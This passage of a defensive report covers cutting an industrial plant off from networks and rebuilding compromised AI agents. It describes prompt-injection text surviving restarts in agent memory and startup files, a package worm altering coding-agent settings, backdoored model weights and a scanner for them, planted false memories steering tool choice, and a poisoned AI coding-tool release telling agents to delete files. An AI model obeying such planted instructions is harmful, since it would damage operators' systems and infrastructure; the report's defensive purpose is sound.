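| Documents | The wiring diagrams and controller software are on the office network |
| Licences | Staff can't reinstall a program because it can't reach its licence server |

An AI agent may need an outside connection to run at all. If the pump agent's model runs in a supplier's data centre, the agent stops working as soon as the plant disconnects, and staff have to operate the pump by hand.

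Some of these failures appear only after hours or days, because computers often store logins and network addresses for that long. The plant can pass a one-hour test and still fail on the third day. To catch these failures, the test has to continue after the stored copies expire, or engineers have to clear them before it starts.

ASD's ACSC also recommends testing all vital systems together. Suppose the pump station gets its login service from the treatment works, and the treatment works gets its time signal from the pump station's link to the office. Each site might pass when tested alone, because the other is still connected, but fail when the operator disconnects both.

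NCSC recommends that before adding a connection, the operator write down whether it will make the plant depend on an outside service. This is much easier than finding the dependency years later, though it doesn't help with connections that already exist.

Staff who normally coordinate by company email also need another way to reach one another and a paper copy of the isolation plan. In a widespread crisis, many operators will call the same equipment suppliers and incident responders, so ASD's ACSC recommends checking in advance which customers those firms have agreed to help first.

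Once the plant is disconnected, engineers need to make sure it stays disconnected. They can inspect the routing tables, which record where network equipment sends data, and repeatedly test whether either side can reach the other. These checks matter most where software provides the separation. For example, a virtual network keeps two groups of machines apart on shared equipment, but an attacker who controls that equipment can reconnect them. ASD's ACSC considers such controls minimally effective and accepts them only as an interim measure.

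### What gets worse during isolation

The longer a plant stays disconnected, the more security patches it misses. If suppliers release an important patch every two weeks, it will miss about six in three months. Reconnecting exposes the unpatched flaws, so the operator should install the patches first, which requires a way to get them into the plant while it is still disconnected.

Isolation also stops a security team elsewhere from receiving the plant's logs, so the team may miss an intruder who got in before the plant disconnected. A data diode that sends logs out solves this, but because it carries data only one way, the team would have to phone or visit to warn the plant about a new kind of attack.

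### Rebuilding a compromised agent

An AI agent may be harder to restore than a server because more kinds of stored state can influence what it does. Matsuoka argues that replacing the model doesn't end a compromise if the attacker's text is still in the agent's memory or startup files. In the OpenClaw experiments he summarises, the attack text survived five restarts in all 90 trials that tested this.

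In his recovery plan, the operator first restricts what the agents can do by withdrawing their credentials, blocking outgoing connections, turning off automatic forwarding and synchronisation, and making shared storage read-only. The operator can do this without knowing where the compromise is. Investigators then save the logs and record hashes of the stored state before anyone changes it. Finally, the operator rebuilds each part from a source that the agents could not alter.

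The table covers the main parts. Some of the ways back in the last column are illustrations and don't come from Matsuoka.

| Stored state | How to rebuild or check it | How the compromise can return |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights and add-ons | Reinstall an approved version and compare its hash | The approved version was already poisoned |
| Memory and summaries | Rebuild from records that show who wrote each entry | A summary repeats an entry that somebody deleted |
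| Retrieval store, the documents an agent searches | Build a new index from checked documents | The index imports the poisoned document again |
| Skills and plugins | Reinstall fixed, approved versions | An automatic update brings back the bad version |
| Startup files and configuration | Compare every file with an approved copy | Another agent or program rewrites a file |
| Credentials | Issue new ones after the rebuild | An agent that is still compromised reads the new ones |
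| Backups | Use a copy from before the compromise, stored where agents can't change it | The copy already contains the attacker's text |

If one part of a compromised agent isn't restored, it can reinfect the others. Suppose the waterworks reinstalls the mail agent's model and startup file but keeps its memory. The agent starts cleanly, searches its memory for an old supplier message, and follows an instruction it finds there to add a line to its startup file. The startup file is now compromised again, and clearing the memory alone won't fix the agent.

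The same thing can happen between agents. If the mail agent and a calendar agent share a memory store, an engineer might clean the mail agent and the store at nine o'clock and the calendar agent at ten. If the calendar agent writes the attacker's text back into the store at half past nine and the mail agent reads it, the mail agent will be compromised again even though both agents have been cleaned by ten. Matsuoka therefore wants synchronisation to stay off until everything is clean.

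Configuration files need as much attention as memory. In May 2026, a malicious program called Mini Shai-Hulud infected about 323 packages in npm, a public library of software components. According to Matsuoka, it changed the settings of AI coding agents so that a command ran at the start of every session. The command searched the computer for other projects and copied itself into them. Installing a new model or clearing the conversation history would not have removed the command.

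The weights are the hardest part to check, because a matching hash doesn't show that the release was safe. Matsuoka describes a scanner for hidden triggers that caught 36 of 41 poisoned models and flagged none of 13 clean ones. The models were relatively small, and the scanner may miss triggers that depend on context. In another experiment he cites, ordinary safety training did not reliably remove a hidden behaviour.

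Even careful cleaning is likely to miss something in a large fleet. Suppose the operator has a 95% chance of fully cleaning each of the seven kinds of state, and the chances are independent. Each agent then has about a 70% chance of being completely clean, and the chance that 20 agents are all clean is less than one in a thousand. Whether the remaining compromise spreads again depends on the reproduction number, so an operator who can't be sure of cleaning everything should keep the links between agents restricted after the rebuild.

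Choosing the right backup is also harder than it was for Change. Its investigators could look for logins and programs that didn't belong, but an agent's memory may contain a false technical fact that looks like all the others. In one experiment that Matsuoka summarises, three such records steered an agent's choice of tools in up to 86% of attempts. If nobody can tell when the false record arrived, the operator may have to restore a much older backup and lose months of genuine memories.

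Matsuoka recommends restoring network and messaging permissions gradually, after issuing new credentials and running tests. The waterworks could first let the mail agent send only service dates, with an operator approving each stop, and remove the approval step after a few weeks without problems. His plan is an analysis of what recovery would require, and he reports no trial of using it to clean a compromised fleet.

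### The link that carries both attack and repair

Cutting every link to a compromised agent contains it, but the operator may need those links to repair it.

| What the link carries | Risk if it stays open | Cost if the operator cuts it |
|---|---|---|
| Patches | An attacker sends a harmful update | The agent keeps the flaw that let the attacker in |
| Alerts | A compromised agent sends false alarms or false reassurance | Nobody outside learns what the agent is doing |
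| Stop commands | An attacker stops a healthy system | The operator can't stop a harmful one |

The stop command is often the easiest to replace, because the operator can stop an agent without reaching it. Revoking the mail agent's credentials at the mail server prevents it from sending anything, whatever state it is in. A pump agent wired directly to the motor needs a switch on site instead.

An operator could also give an agent that runs a pump permissions that expire every hour unless somebody renews them. If the link fails, the agent stops by itself within an hour. But an attacker could then stop the pump by blocking the renewals, and a plant that disconnects on purpose would stop its own healthy agent. The pump would need a safe setting to return to, such as a fixed speed, when the permissions expire.

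Patches have to reach the agent itself. The operator can keep a route for them in several ways.

| Repair route | What it prevents | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Signed updates | Changes to the update on its way from the supplier | A compromised supplier can sign a harmful update |
| Separate management network | Attacks from the ordinary network | An intruder in it can reach every system it manages |
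| Link that opens only when needed | Attacks from outside while it is closed | An attacker already inside can wait for it to open |
| Physical access | Attacks over any network | Visits are slow, and visitors can carry in infected media |

Signed updates are probably the easiest option, but they make the supplier's release process a target. Matsuoka recounts that in July 2025 an attacker added instructions to an official release of Amazon Q Developer, an AI coding tool, telling the agent to delete local files and cloud resources. The instructions failed only because of a syntax error. Checking that the release came from Amazon would probably not have stopped it, because it did come through Amazon's official channel. The corrected version came through the same channel, so a customer who had blocked it before the attack would have missed both the harmful release and the repair.

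Waiting a week before installing updates would give other customers time to discover a bad release, but it would also leave every known flaw unpatched for that week. It may be better to install the update on one agent with no important permissions, watch it for a day or two and then update the others, although a bad release that stays dormant during the trial would go undetected.

A separate management network doesn't depend on the links the operator has cut. ASD's ACSC recommends dedicated cables and ports, and computers that staff use only for administration. This is expensive, and operators with scattered sites may have to run the network over a phone company's lines with strong encryption. NCSC advises that an administrator's computer be at least as trustworthy as the system it manages. That is a good reason to keep AI agents that read outside text off the management network, since one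 successful prompt injection there could undo the isolation everywhere.

The NCSC also recommends opening links only when somebody needs them. A supplier's link that is open for two hours a week is closed almost 99% of the time, which greatly reduces an outside attacker's chances to use it. Limiting the hours helps less if the supplier itself is compromised, because the attacker can then send something harmful while the link is open.

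Physical access is slow when there are many sites. If a company has 200 pumping stations and two crews that can each visit three a day, an urgent patch takes 34 days to reach them all. NCSC advises operators to check that their contracts let suppliers switch from remote support to site visits. Those visits may be hard to arrange once every other customer wants them too.

For safety emergencies, operators can keep a "break-glass" account that bypasses the usual controls. Because this account is an obvious target for attackers, NCSC says any attempt to use it should trigger the most serious alarm at the organisation's security centre. In an isolated plant, that alarm reaches an outside security centre only if the operator has kept an outgoing link.
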